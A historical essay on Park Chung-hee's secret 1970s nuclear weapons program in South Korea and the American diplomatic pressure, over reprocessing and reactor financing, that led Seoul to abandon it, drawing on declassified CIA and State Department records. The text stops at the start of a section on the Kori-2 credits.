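# South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program of the 1970s and American Coercion to End It

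## Bomb material, safeguards and the alliance

In the early 1970s the government of Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from his 1961 coup until his assassination in 1979, secretly sought the means to build nuclear weapons. The United States, the country's protector, found out and pressed it to stop. American officials threatened the alliance and the financing of South Korean power reactors, and they also pressed the foreign suppliers. Choi and Lee (2024) argue in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that France and Canada did much to determine the outcome. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1975 and officially ended the program in January 1976. It has no bomb today, though its governments have kept asking how much nuclear technology Washington will let them own. The episode is also one of the few precedents for judging whether the United States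 would use the same methods on an ally that tried to build its own frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached anywhere.

Much of the dispute between South Korea and the United States in the 1970s concerned one plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant could endanger the alliance because plutonium can be used to make bombs.

### Two routes to a bomb

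A fission bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass. In 1970 this required huge gaseous-diffusion plants, which only a handful of states owned.

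Every reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel makes some plutonium, because uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, turns into plutonium-239. Extracting the plutonium is harder. Used fuel is lethally radioactive, so operators have to cut it up, dissolve it in acid behind thick shielding and separate the plutonium chemically. This process, called reprocessing, is expensive and dangerous, but it relies on chemistry that an industrializing country might hope to manage if it could buy the plant. Park's planners took this route, and the scheme he approved in September 1972 called for reactors from Canada and reprocessing technology from France, as Han (2018) recounts in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*.

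South Korea had a technical reason for choosing Canada, whose CANDU reactor could run on natural uranium and so did not depend on an enrichment supplier who might cut off deliveries. A reactor's moderator slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Light-water reactors, the American type, use ordinary water as the moderator, but it also absorbs many neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched. Heavy-water reactors such as the CANDU use water in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. This absorbs far fewer neutrons, so the fuel does not need enrichment.

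How a reactor is refuelled also affects how easily it can supply bomb material. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and makes a bomb harder to design. Weapon builders therefore want fuel that has spent only a short time inside. The operator of a light-water reactor must shut it down and open the pressure vessel to reach the fuel, which is costly to do early and easy for an inspector to notice. A CANDU refuels while running. Machines push short fuel bundles through its tubes daily, so the operator can take some out early without a shutdown, and inspectors have thousands of bundles to count. Park's government also wanted a Canadian research reactor, the NRX, which Choi and Lee say gave easier control over the plutonium mix in the spent fuel.

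Plutonium from a light-water reactor can still be used in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, applies the same threshold to nearly all plutonium, whatever reactor it came from. A bomb maker needs a reprocessing plant with either type of reactor, so the United States focused on reprocessing.

### What the NPT allows and what inspectors can detect

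The NPT, which entered into force in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, members keep a right to civilian nuclear energy. The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member may own both kinds of plant, under inspection, and lawfully come close to a bomb, a position specialists call nuclear latency. A member may also leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

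IAEA inspectors judge how much missing material is a concern by the significant quantity, which the agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, defined as uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that these figures are working thresholds for planning inspections and include an allowance for manufacturing losses. Writers often mistake them for the minimum a bomb requires.

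Time matters as much as weight. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon, supposing that it had already built the facilities and tested everything else:

| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as a reprocessing plant produces | 1–3 weeks |
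| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months |

A country with separated plutonium is thus weeks from having bomb parts, while a country with only used fuel is months away and must still reprocess it. Even perfect inspections at a declared reprocessing plant can leave other governments very little time to react.

The basic method is bookkeeping. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count and weigh it, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They look for both sudden removals and gradual ones that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. The glossary lists ways a state could cheat, such as falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel assemblies for real ones, and borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection.

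Nuclear accounting works poorly for material that nobody has declared. Before late 1975, under an agreement of January 1968, the IAEA safeguarded only the items that the United States had supplied to South Korea. It still works item by item in India, Israel and Pakistan, and its annual finding for those three, as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, covers only the items "to which safeguards had been applied." South Korea's NPT safeguards agreement, which extended inspection to all its nuclear material, took effect on 14 November 1975, according to the IAEA's country record, *Korea, Republic of*. Even then the agency had weak tools for finding secret sites. It did not adopt a model for a stronger arrangement, the Additional Protocol, until 1997, and South Korea brought its own into force in 2004.

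### American fuel and American consent

South Korea had accepted tighter limits than the NPT's in its agreements with the United States, its main nuclear supplier. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires such an agreement, usually called a "123 agreement," before the United States exports reactors or fuel.

According to Choi and Lee, the first agreement, of February 1956, provided six kilograms of low-enriched uranium for research reactors, kept the leftover fuel under American control, and barred South Korea from enriching or reprocessing with American materials and facilities unless Washington agreed. Six kilograms was too little for power stations, and from the autumn of 1972 Seoul pushed for more. Choi and Lee write that Washington consented because it expected South Korea to keep buying American reactors.

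The two governments signed the replacement, the *Agreement for Cooperation Concerning Civil Uses of Atomic Energy*, on 24 November 1972, about eleven weeks after Park had approved his plutonium plan. It allowed for 12,900 kilograms of uranium-235, including 12,700 for the 600-megawatt reactor at Kori. The fuel would normally be no more than 20 percent enriched. Article VIII, which became important later, required any reprocessing of American-supplied fuel to take place "in facilities acceptable to both Parties," after a joint determination that safeguards could be effectively applied there. The same condition covered any other change to the form or content of fuel taken out of a reactor. Because the determination had to be joint, either government could block such work by withholding its agreement.

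In other articles of the agreement, South Korea guaranteed that it would not use American material or equipment, or any plutonium produced with them, for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose. If it broke the terms and did not correct the breach, the United States could end the agreement and demand its material and equipment back. The United States agreed to suspend its own inspection rights to the extent that IAEA safeguards served the same purpose.

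An amendment of May 1974 raised the ceiling on fuel supply to enough for 5,000 megawatts of reactors. The 1972 text had committed the United States to supply all the fuel the Kori reactor required, but the amendment made enrichment services subject to available capacity. It also extended the agreement from 30 years to 41, to March 2014. The consent clause was unchanged and remained in use. The two governments made a joint determination under it in 2002, and the Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2007) gave notice of the renewal of that determination.

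The clause's weakness, for Washington, was that it covered only American fuel. It did not apply to natural uranium bought elsewhere, burned in a Canadian reactor and reprocessed in a French plant. Choi and Lee interpret Seoul's procurement plans as an attempt to obtain plutonium while keeping to the letter of both the American agreement and the NPT. That seems right about the procurement, but it cannot be right about the purpose, because once South Korea had joined the NPT, a bomb would have been unlawful whoever the suppliers were. Since the French plant did not breach the American agreement, American officials who wanted to stop it had to find leverage elsewhere in the relationship with Seoul.

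### The alliance around 1970

South Korea depended on the United States, its patron, for protection. The two countries had signed a mutual defense treaty in 1953, after the Korean War, but the treaty leaves each government to respond to an attack through its own constitutional processes. American troops stationed in South Korea were therefore a more convincing promise of protection. In 1970 there were two American infantry divisions in the country, and an American general also held operational control of the South Korean forces.

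American nuclear weapons had been in South Korea since 1958. Han explains that President Dwight Eisenhower sent them partly because matching the North with conventional forces would have cost more. They were the visible part of extended deterrence, a state's promise to deter attacks on an ally, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. At the peak in the late 1960s there were roughly 950. Although South Korea's security rested on these weapons, Washington did not consult President Syngman Rhee before deploying them and afterwards refused to tell Seoul how many there were, of what types, or where.

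South Korea depended on the United States economically as well as militarily. Its army used largely American equipment. Its economy relied on exports to grow, and the United States was its biggest customer. Its nuclear power program began with an American reactor burning American-enriched fuel. Han notes that Seoul was negotiating a $275 million loan for the second unit at Kori from the Export-Import Bank, the American government's lender for buyers of American goods.

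In 1970 President Richard Nixon's administration told Seoul that it would begin withdrawing American troops, and it later removed the 7th Division, one of the two US divisions in South Korea. Allies in this position fear abandonment, meaning that their patron will not defend them, and Han traces Park's interest in the bomb to that fear. Choi and Lee stress Washington's reluctance, after Korea and Vietnam, to be drawn into another war by an ally's reckless actions, and its concern that a South Korean bomb would lead others in East Asia to build their own.

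### Outline of events, 1970–2026

Han and Choi and Lee supply most of the dates up to 1992. Orta's *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (2026) supplies the dates for the current nuclear agreement and the talks about changing it.

- **1970:** Washington tells Seoul that it will withdraw some of its troops.
- **September 1972:** Park approves the plan to produce plutonium for weapons.
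- **November 1972:** The United States and South Korea sign their new nuclear agreement.
- **May 1974:** India tests a nuclear device, and Washington starts tightening controls on nuclear exports.
- **October 1974:** South Korea and France's atomic energy commission agree on reprocessing technology.
- **April 1975:** South Korea signs the contract for a French reprocessing plant; Han dates its ratification of the NPT to the same month.
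- **June 1975:** Park tells American journalists that without the American nuclear umbrella his country would develop its own weapons.
- **January 1976:** Seoul officially ends the weapons program.
- **December 1976:** Park's government founds a nuclear fuel institute, which soon attracts suspicion.
- **March 1977:** President Jimmy Carter announces that he will remove American troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea.
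- **1979:** Carter suspends the withdrawal; in October Park's intelligence chief kills him.
- **1980–1982:** The new ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, breaks up the nuclear and missile research organizations.
- **September 1991:** President George H. W. Bush announces the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea.
- **February 1992:** A joint declaration takes effect in which both Koreas renounce nuclear weapons, reprocessing and enrichment.
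- **2004:** South Korea discloses undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments to the IAEA.
- **October 2006:** North Korea tests its first nuclear device.
- **November 2015:** A new nuclear agreement with the United States enters into force, to run until 2035.
- **January 2023:** President Yoon Suk Yeol says that South Korea might build its own weapons if the North Korean threat grows.
- **October 2025:** President Donald Trump approves South Korean nuclear-powered submarines.
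- **November 2025:** A joint fact sheet opens the way to talks on South Korean enrichment and reprocessing.
- **July 2026:** Orta finds Washington hesitant and the outcome of any renegotiation uncertain.

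## What Park was building: a bomb, an option or a bargaining chip

Historians agree that Park's government tried to buy the means of making plutonium and that a military laboratory worked on a warhead, but they disagree about what Park wanted. He may have wanted bombs that his forces could use. He may have wanted an option, or nuclear latency, meaning the ability to build bombs later if he decided to. Or he may have wanted a bargaining chip to give up in return for a firmer American promise to defend South Korea.

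Each aim should leave different traces. A government that means to field weapons needs warhead designers, a missile or aircraft, a target date, a planned number of bombs and rules about who may fire them. A government that wants only an option can buy reprocessing plants, train chemists and leave the warhead for later. A government that wants a bargaining chip has to let the other side see the program, say what it wants in return, and stop once it gets it. The contract for a French reprocessing plant fits all three aims, so it proves little by itself. Secrecy and warhead design are better evidence, because Washington would not offer concessions to stop something it did not know about, and a nuclear warhead has no civilian use.

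The Korean documents that might settle the matter are mostly missing. According to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*, papers from the secret program allegedly went to Chun Doo-hwan's military government in 1980, and a later search of the National Archives did not find them. Many files from the atomic research institute and the defense laboratory have probably also been lost because of poor storage. Historians work mainly from American cables and intelligence studies, and what Korean officials remembered decades later.

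### Why Park feared abandonment

In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, Park's office and residence. Within days North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. Washington urged Seoul to show restraint, negotiated secretly with Pyongyang, and got the crew back after about a year. When North Korea attacked an American EC-121 spy plane in 1969, Nixon prepared a massive retaliation that included nuclear strikes, but he took no military action (Hayes and Moon 2011, *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*).

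Also in 1969, Nixon announced the Nixon Doctrine, under which American allies would take the main responsibility for their own defense. (Lind and Press (2025) date it to 1968, but Nixon was not yet president then.) Over Park's strong objections, he withdrew about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. In 1971 Nixon opened talks with China without consulting Seoul, and Park wondered whether the Americans would next deal with North Korea behind his back. In February 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told South Korea's foreign minister that the country needed to build up its military and rely on itself.

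Writers rank these causes differently. Hayes and Moon call North Korean aggression the most potent cause at one point and put the opening to China first at another. The historian Se Young Jang chooses the troop withdrawal, which she calls "a major catalyst" in a passage quoted in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents. Her explanation, that Park feared Washington would abandon South Korea if its wider strategic interests required it, also covers the other events. On this view, Park doubted American priorities more than American strength, so extra weapons from Washington would not have reassured him.

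The fall of Saigon in April 1975 came too late to explain how the program began, though it is often listed among the causes. By then Park had approved the plutonium plan, reached agreement with the French on reprocessing technology and authorized work on a warhead. Choi (2013), in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*, argues more plausibly that the collapse of South Vietnam made Park speed up. Park had reason to be alarmed about North Korea. Soldiers had found North Korean tunnels under the demilitarized zone. In 1974 a gunman who said he was acting for a pro-North Korean group in Japan had tried to kill Park, whose wife died in the attack. In April 1975 the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, went to Beijing and asked the Chinese for support in taking Seoul, but they refused.

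Park also found the alarm useful at home. On 13 May 1975, two weeks after Saigon fell, he issued Emergency Decree No. 9, which banned criticism of his government and constitution, whatever the critic's politics. His public speeches about abandonment are therefore weak evidence of what he believed. The procurement is better evidence because it began in secret, before Vietnam could serve as a pretext.

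Choi raises an objection to the idea that Park wanted the bomb for security. The United States kept about 600 nuclear weapons in South Korea in the mid-1970s, so a few Korean warheads would have taken much time and money and added little. That was true as long as the American weapons stayed, but Park had no control over them, and he had just watched an American president withdraw a division without his consent.

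### Project 890

The fullest account of the secret program comes from a June 1978 CIA study, declassified in 2005 and summarized by Hayes and Moon. The executive vice president of the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), the defense ministry's weapons laboratory, ran the program, which was code-named Project 890. By 1975 he had three teams, isolated from one another, working on missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads.

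The nuclear team had about fifty scientists and technicians, including South Koreans whom ADD had recruited from abroad. They worked in groups on warheads, high explosives and computer codes. A plutonium bomb requires all three because it works by implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium evenly from every side until it can sustain a chain reaction. If the squeeze is uneven, the bomb fizzles, so designers need precisely shaped explosives, many test firings and calculations of how the metal will behave. The CIA considered the explosive system the hardest part of a weapon to develop. The team, it wrote, "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and apparently made little progress.

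Project 890's missile team had more than 250 people by mid-1976, working on propellants, mechanics, electronics, testing and computing. The nuclear team was at most a fifth of that size, and the chemical team was smaller still. Missiles were useful even without nuclear warheads, because North Korea could shell Seoul with artillery and short-range rockets, and Park wanted to threaten Pyongyang in return. Most of the project's staff would have had work to do even if nobody had planned a bomb, so its total size exaggerates the nuclear effort.

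Park ordered the missile, called Baekgom (White Bear), in May 1974. ADD based it on the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile that could also strike ground targets. South Korea had 72 of them, with a range of about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometers) with a 1,100-pound warhead, according to the CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development*, an interagency study of January 1975. They could already reach Pyongyang from just behind the demilitarized zone. ADD wanted a range of 350 kilometers, enough to reach the industrial city of Hamhung and Sinuiju, on the Chinese border.

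By May 1976 its engineers had nearly finished an initial design that kept only the original's control surfaces and part of its hydraulics. They planned to replace the vacuum tubes in the guidance system with solid-state electronics. They had cast a reduced-scale motor with French help, and ground tests in mid-1976 showed that the propellant worked. They had not built a prototype by the end of that year.

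The choice of missile limited the weight of the bomb. An ordinary Nike Hercules could carry a warhead of no more than 1,100 pounds, or about 500 kilograms, whereas the bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed more than four tonnes. In 1978 CIA analysts guessed at a simple design, a solid ball of plutonium inside a heavy uranium layer, with a yield of up to twenty kilotons. They allowed 300 to 350 kilograms for the implosion system and another 100 for fuzes, power supplies and casing. They had no specific information about the warhead ADD had in mind, so these figures describe what would have fitted the missile.

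South Korea could have delivered a bomb more easily by aircraft than by missile. According to the January 1975 study, its two squadrons of F-4D fighter-bombers were already adequate for any target in North Korea, though air defenses might stop some of them. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (2011) cites Sung Gul Hong, a scholar of the program, as saying that an F-4 could carry a 1,800-kilogram weapon. A country in a hurry for one crude bomb would have built it for the aircraft. The CIA inferred from ADD's fixation on missiles that Seoul wanted a number of devices. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because the missile also had a conventional use.

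South Korea lacked much of what a working nuclear force would need. The CIA found that nobody in Seoul had considered who would hold the weapons or who could order their use, and that no official had written a study of the arguments for and against having them. Park had made the decision alone after a general briefing, and he refused to delegate oversight. To win funding, ADD exaggerated its abilities. These gaps count somewhat against an imminent weapons program, but less than they may seem to, because a government with no plutonium can postpone deciding who will hold the weapons.

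### What Seoul tried to buy

The warhead team had nothing to put in a warhead. South Korea's two research reactors were American, under IAEA safeguards and unsuited to making plutonium. Its planners approached foreign suppliers for nearly everything else:

| Facility | Supplier | What it would have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| CANDU power reactor, 600 megawatts | Canada | Electricity, and used fuel that operators could remove early |
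| NRX research reactor | Canada | Plutonium well suited to weapons |
| Reprocessing plant | France | Plutonium separated from used fuel |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant | Belgium | Reactor fuel containing plutonium, and experience in handling the metal's compounds |
| Solid-propellant plant | Lockheed in California, then a French company | Motors for the long-range missile |

The NRX was the most suspicious item because India had used a Canadian reactor of this type to make the plutonium for its nuclear test of May 1974. CIA analysts called the Belgian plant "the last key of the back end of the nuclear fuel cycle" because it would have let South Korea handle plutonium at every stage after the reactor.

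According to the CIA, Blue House staff saw these facilities as "a necessary component of a covert program within the military." The scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), which was to run the plants, knew that reprocessing could supply material for weapons, but the CIA thought they cared mainly about electricity. Their plans called for a research plant by 1975, a commercial one by 1982–85, and breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn, from 1987. American policy had encouraged such ambitions until 1974. Many South Korean engineers believed, as the country's diplomats claimed, that the French plant was civilian.

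### How many bombs a year

In October 1975 Hahm Pyong-choon, South Korea's ambassador in Washington, argued to Robert Ingersoll, the American deputy secretary of state, that the French plant was too small to produce weapons material. Ingersoll replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium if it ran for a year without interruption. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating." Burr estimates that 20 kilograms would be enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

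Twenty kilograms of plutonium would be enough for about 3.2 bombs if each contained as much as the Nagasaki bomb, which held about 6.2 kilograms. At the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, it would be enough for 2.5.

The CIA's 1978 study estimated that the facilities KAERI was exploring by 1974 could produce enough plutonium for "about one weapon per year," or 6 to 8 kilograms, roughly a third of Ingersoll's number. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing different plants. Hayes and Moon apply the lower figure both to KAERI's fuel and reprocessing plans in general and to the Belgian facility, while Ingersoll meant the French one. Their description of the Belgian plant is puzzling, because a mixed-oxide plant uses plutonium that another plant has already separated. Ingersoll also assumed a year without a stoppage, which was unlikely for a new plant with a new crew. He was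 trying to win an argument, so he had good reason to quote the maximum.

The fuel supply may also explain the difference between the two figures. A reprocessing plant can extract only the plutonium that a reactor has made. As a rule of thumb, a reactor burning natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces in a day. India's Canadian reactor had a capacity of 40 megawatts. A similar one running 70 percent of the time would make 40 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 9,200 grams a year, enough for one bomb with some left over. If South Korea had relied on the NRX for its weapons plutonium, more than half of the French plant's capacity would have gone unused. The match with the CIA's figure may be a coincidence, but it shows that both numbers could be right.

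Power reactors would have removed that limit. A 600-megawatt reactor makes on the order of 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, though this plutonium is less convenient for weapons and inspectors would have been watching the reactor. Choi writes that in January 1975 Kim Young-ju, the South Korean ambassador in Ottawa, who was handling the purchase of a CANDU power reactor, told Park it would allow the country to build three to six nuclear missiles a year. Kim added that making the weapons secretly would be impossible if the United States restricted uranium supplies. His estimate has the same lower end as Burr's for the French plant.

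Analysts in the CIA-led study of January 1975 expected technical problems to hold South Korea back much more than money. They estimated that a small program, making one or two weapons a year, would cost about $200 million over the decade leading up to its first test. South Korea was planning to spend about $1 billion on defense in 1975 alone. A larger program built around a Korean copy of the CANDU reactor would have cost about $100 million a year, or 3 to 4 percent of government spending.

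### When Park decided, and how soon he could have had a bomb

Korean accounts date the decision to 1972. Choi writes that early that year Park ordered Oh Won-chol, the aide in charge of the defense industry, to secure nuclear weapons technology. According to Han, Park approved a plan drafted by Oh that September. It was titled as a plan for developing nuclear fuel, but it covered the types of nuclear weapons, how many of each South Korea would need, and ways to obtain weapon-grade plutonium. Burr, drawing on Jang, also dates the start of Project 890 to the early 1970s. The CIA concluded that cabinet-level discussion began as early as 1969 but that Park decided to go ahead only in late 1974.

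These accounts probably describe two decisions. In 1972 Park approved a search for plutonium, and the CIA itself found that a lone physicist at ADD, helped by an explosives technician, had been working on a weapon design since then. In December 1974 Park authorized a proper design team. If so, the dispute is about when preparation became a program. The earlier date is less well documented, since Han relies on a Korean magazine's 2016 collection of memoirs and Choi on a 2010 magazine article. But the CIA's knowledge of the Blue House was also limited. Its analysts listed Oh among the officials who came to oppose the weapons work in late 1975, whereas Hong says he helped direct it and hide it from the Americans. Oh may have changed his mind, or the CIA may have misread him.

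Han's account of the 1972 plan, if accurate, is the best single piece of evidence for a military purpose, because the plan projected a number of warheads. A program to make reactor fuel would not need that figure, and neither would a bluff aimed at Washington, at least in a document Washington was not supposed to see.

The sources give three timelines for a first bomb. An American report prepared for Kissinger in November 1974 relayed a claim that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. The same report estimated that South Korea could have weapons by 1980 if it violated safeguards. In March 1975 the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that an interagency study had concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles within ten years.

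That last figure misstates the study. The study was still secret when Burr described it in 2017, so he relied on the State Department's summary. The CIA released the text, with deletions, in October 2024. The analysts wrote that they did not believe South Korea could produce a device in less than ten years, but the State Department's summary gave ten years as the maximum.

The corrected figure does not necessarily contradict the estimate of 1980. The ten-year judgment follows a passage about South Korea building its own reactor, heavy-water plant and separation plant, all free of inspection, and it appears to apply to that route. In one of the analysts' scenarios, a Korean copy of the CANDU would not be ready until mid-1987. The estimate of 1980 assumed that Seoul would break its safeguards commitments and so could use material from facilities it had bought. A supplier embargo could block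 this faster route by stopping the foreign purchases. The 1977 date was either a wish or a boast, since in 1975 South Korea had no plutonium and no plant for separating any.

The CIA's analysts may have been too cautious in places. They doubted Park's plan for a missile in five years and thought ten more realistic, yet South Korea successfully tested one in September 1978. The missile drew heavily on an American design, and a successful test did not make it a deployed weapon, but South Korean engineers had moved faster than the analysts expected.

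### The interview of June 1975 and the bargaining reading

On 12 June 1975 the *Washington Post* published an interview with Park by the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak. In the text Choi reproduces, Park claimed a nuclear capability but said his country was not developing it and was honoring the NPT. If the American nuclear umbrella were removed, he said, "we would have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves." He also warned that without American ground troops the North might miscalculate and American promises would carry much less weight. Han quotes a blunter version, perhaps because it had been translated into Korean and back, in which South Korea would do "everything including nuclear weapon development."

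Park was wrong, or lying, on both factual points. South Korea did not have the capability, as Choi notes, and it was trying to develop one. Exaggerating the capability while concealing the program was a sensible way to bargain, since it gave Washington something to worry about without admitting to anything Washington could punish. When the American defense secretary, James Schlesinger, came to Seoul in August, Park played the remark down. He said he had only answered a hypothetical question and had told Novak that the United States would not withdraw its nuclear umbrella.

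Choi builds on the interview to argue more broadly that by August 1975 Park had little to lose by trading the project for a long-term American troop presence and a continued nuclear umbrella. Park could not make a bomb soon, Washington was already obstructing his suppliers, and the investment in nuclear power would still pay off if he gave up the weapon. Choi and Lee add that Seoul showed it was willing to stop before it officially did, and used the delay to discuss compensation. They place Jang among the scholars who see the program as leverage. Her emphasis on abandonment is compatible with that view, because a leader who fears that his patron will leave has good reason to bargain for a promise that it will stay.

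The bargaining-chip argument explains Park's behavior after the Americans discovered the program much better than his behavior before. From 1972 to 1974 he kept it secret from the United States, the only government that could have offered him concessions to stop. ADD even decided against using American firms' technology to modify the Nike Hercules radar, for fear of exposing the program. In 1974 a foreign ministry official told the American embassy that the South Korean intelligence service and defense ministry opposed ratifying the NPT. Blue House staff studied the case of Israel, which kept receiving American military aid although many suspected it of building nuclear weapons. They concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean capability too, which implies that they were not planning to trade it away.

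There is some evidence to the contrary. Park reportedly told Korean journalists in 1974 that he had ordered bombs by 1977. If he did, he was either careless with his secret or wanted the story to spread. His government controlled the press, so he could expect the remark to stay out of the newspapers. But he must have known that American diplomats also talked to Korean journalists.

Choi and Lee also overstate the interview's effect when they write that it shook the White House and that substantial American pressure followed. The American campaign against the program was already under way. US National Security Council officials had concluded by 3 March 1975 that South Korea was in the initial stages of a weapons program, and the next day the State Department told its Seoul embassy that its basic objective was to discourage the effort. The interview may have hardened American opinion, and Ingersoll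 took it as confirmation of Park's intentions.

Choi's account is compatible with a change in Park's purpose. He writes that South Korea altered its original plan once the Americans discovered it, and that Park still wanted a weapons program in the long run in case American troops left. Hayes and Moon see a similar shift, from seeking a nuclear option for its military value to using the effort to gain leverage over Washington. Of the first stage, the CIA judged that in late 1974 Park had decided to acquire the capacity to build bombs, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk," but had not decided to build them. Burr also thinks Park may have wanted latency, and notes that American officials once called it "nuclear pregnancy."

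An option best describes what Park was building up to 1975, though not a harmless one, since he had paid people to design a warhead, which goes well beyond owning a reprocessing plant. After 1975 he bargained with what he had. The strongest objection is that the CIA may have caught a weapons program early, before it had produced the schedules and command arrangements that would identify it as one. Nothing in the American record rules that out, and the 1972 plan lends it some support.

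Tristan Volpe's work helps to explain the program's weakness as a bargaining chip. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that countries threatening proliferation to win concessions do best with a moderate level of nuclear latency. His later book, *Leveraging Latency*, argues that, contrary to the common view, a state does not necessarily gain leverage as it gets closer to a bomb. A threat works only if the target believes that giving way will end the danger, and a state very close to a bomb finds it harder to promise convincingly that it will stop. The book's case studies are Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, so applying its argument to Park extends it beyond those cases. Panda and Volpe (2024), in *Limited Leverage*, examine South Korea's use of latency in alliance bargaining after President Yoon's remarks of January 2023.

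On this scale, Park had too little capability. He had about fifty people working on a warhead with poor results, a missile that existed only on paper, and a contract for a plant that the French had not yet built. Without foreign help, he could not have carried out his threat for perhaps ten years. His assurances also lacked credibility, because he had told an American newspaper that he was not developing a nuclear capability when Washington already had evidence that he was. His leverage depended on France and Canada delivering what they had offered to sell, and the United States could negotiate with them too.

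## American threats and offers, 1975–1976

Between March 1975 and January 1976, American officials tried to get South Korea to cancel its contract for the French reprocessing plant. They relied partly on coercion, which means getting a state to change course by threatening a penalty it can avoid by complying. Their main threat was to withhold American financing for a power reactor. For coercion to work, the target must believe both the threat and the assurance that complying will prevent the penalty. Park would have had no reason to cancel if he thought the Americans were bluffing, or if he expected them to withhold the money whatever he did.

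American officials used persuasion and inducements along with coercion. They tried to persuade Korean scientists that a small reprocessing plant made no economic sense, an argument that carried no threat. They offered inducements, or rewards for complying, such as help with making reactor fuel. They also asked France not to hurry the sale of the plant. This was a step toward denial, which means taking away a country's ability to build a weapon, whatever it decides.

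### From suspicion to policy

In July 1974 Philip Habib, the departing American ambassador in Seoul, reported a "visceral feeling" at the embassy that most senior South Korean defense planners wanted the ability to produce nuclear weapons eventually. His evidence was little more than conversations with diplomats and a newspaper editorial. American diplomats at the IAEA shared his worry and added that Korean experts were looking into reprocessing technology in Western Europe. The warning to Secretary of State Kissinger that November was written as a model for a new system of alerts about problems likely to become pressing within six to nine months. According to Burr, it recommended cooperating early with other nuclear suppliers and using some American "political leverage."

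A French diplomat confirmed to the head of the American arms control agency that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The American embassy in Seoul set out its evidence in a tightly restricted cable and found a "strong presumption" that the South Korean government had decided to begin a weapons program. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017) credits Richard Lawless, a CIA officer, with discovering the secret program, and quotes his remark from early 1975 that "something is clearly afoot." The embassy had voiced its suspicion months earlier, though Lawless may have found the proof.

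The interagency study of January 1975 turned the suspicion into an official judgment. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, later put the intelligence agencies' conclusion in one line for Kissinger: South Korea had started a priority weapons program on Park's specific instruction. (Habib had by then become the assistant secretary of state for East Asia. Winston Lord ran the department's policy planning staff.)

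In March 1975 the State Department told the embassy that it wanted to "inhibit to the fullest possible extent" any South Korean development of a nuclear explosive or a missile to carry one. It planned to keep sensitive technology out of South Korea, get Seoul to ratify the NPT and watch the country's nuclear facilities more closely. The plan did not require any American official to tell Park to stop, and Richard Sneider, the new ambassador, found it too indirect. The embassy asked for "a more explicit course" in *ROK Plans to Develop Nuclear Weapons and Missiles*, a State Department cable of 12 March. Sneider warned against "pussy-footing" and wanted a "direct, early, and firm" approach.

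Washington chose to go more slowly and settle its legal rights before objecting to the French plant. American officials read the consent clause of the 1972 nuclear agreement as a veto over reprocessing any fuel from American-supplied reactors, and they wanted Seoul to confirm this. The question had become urgent because a senior Korean official had told the Canadian ambassador that the French plant would process fuel from American reactors. Sneider told the ambassador that Washington had not agreed to this. The Americans had modest leverage because the first fuel for the Kori-1 reactor, due in August, needed an export license, which they planned to recommend once Seoul confirmed their reading. Seoul accepted it that summer.

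### The Kori-2 credits

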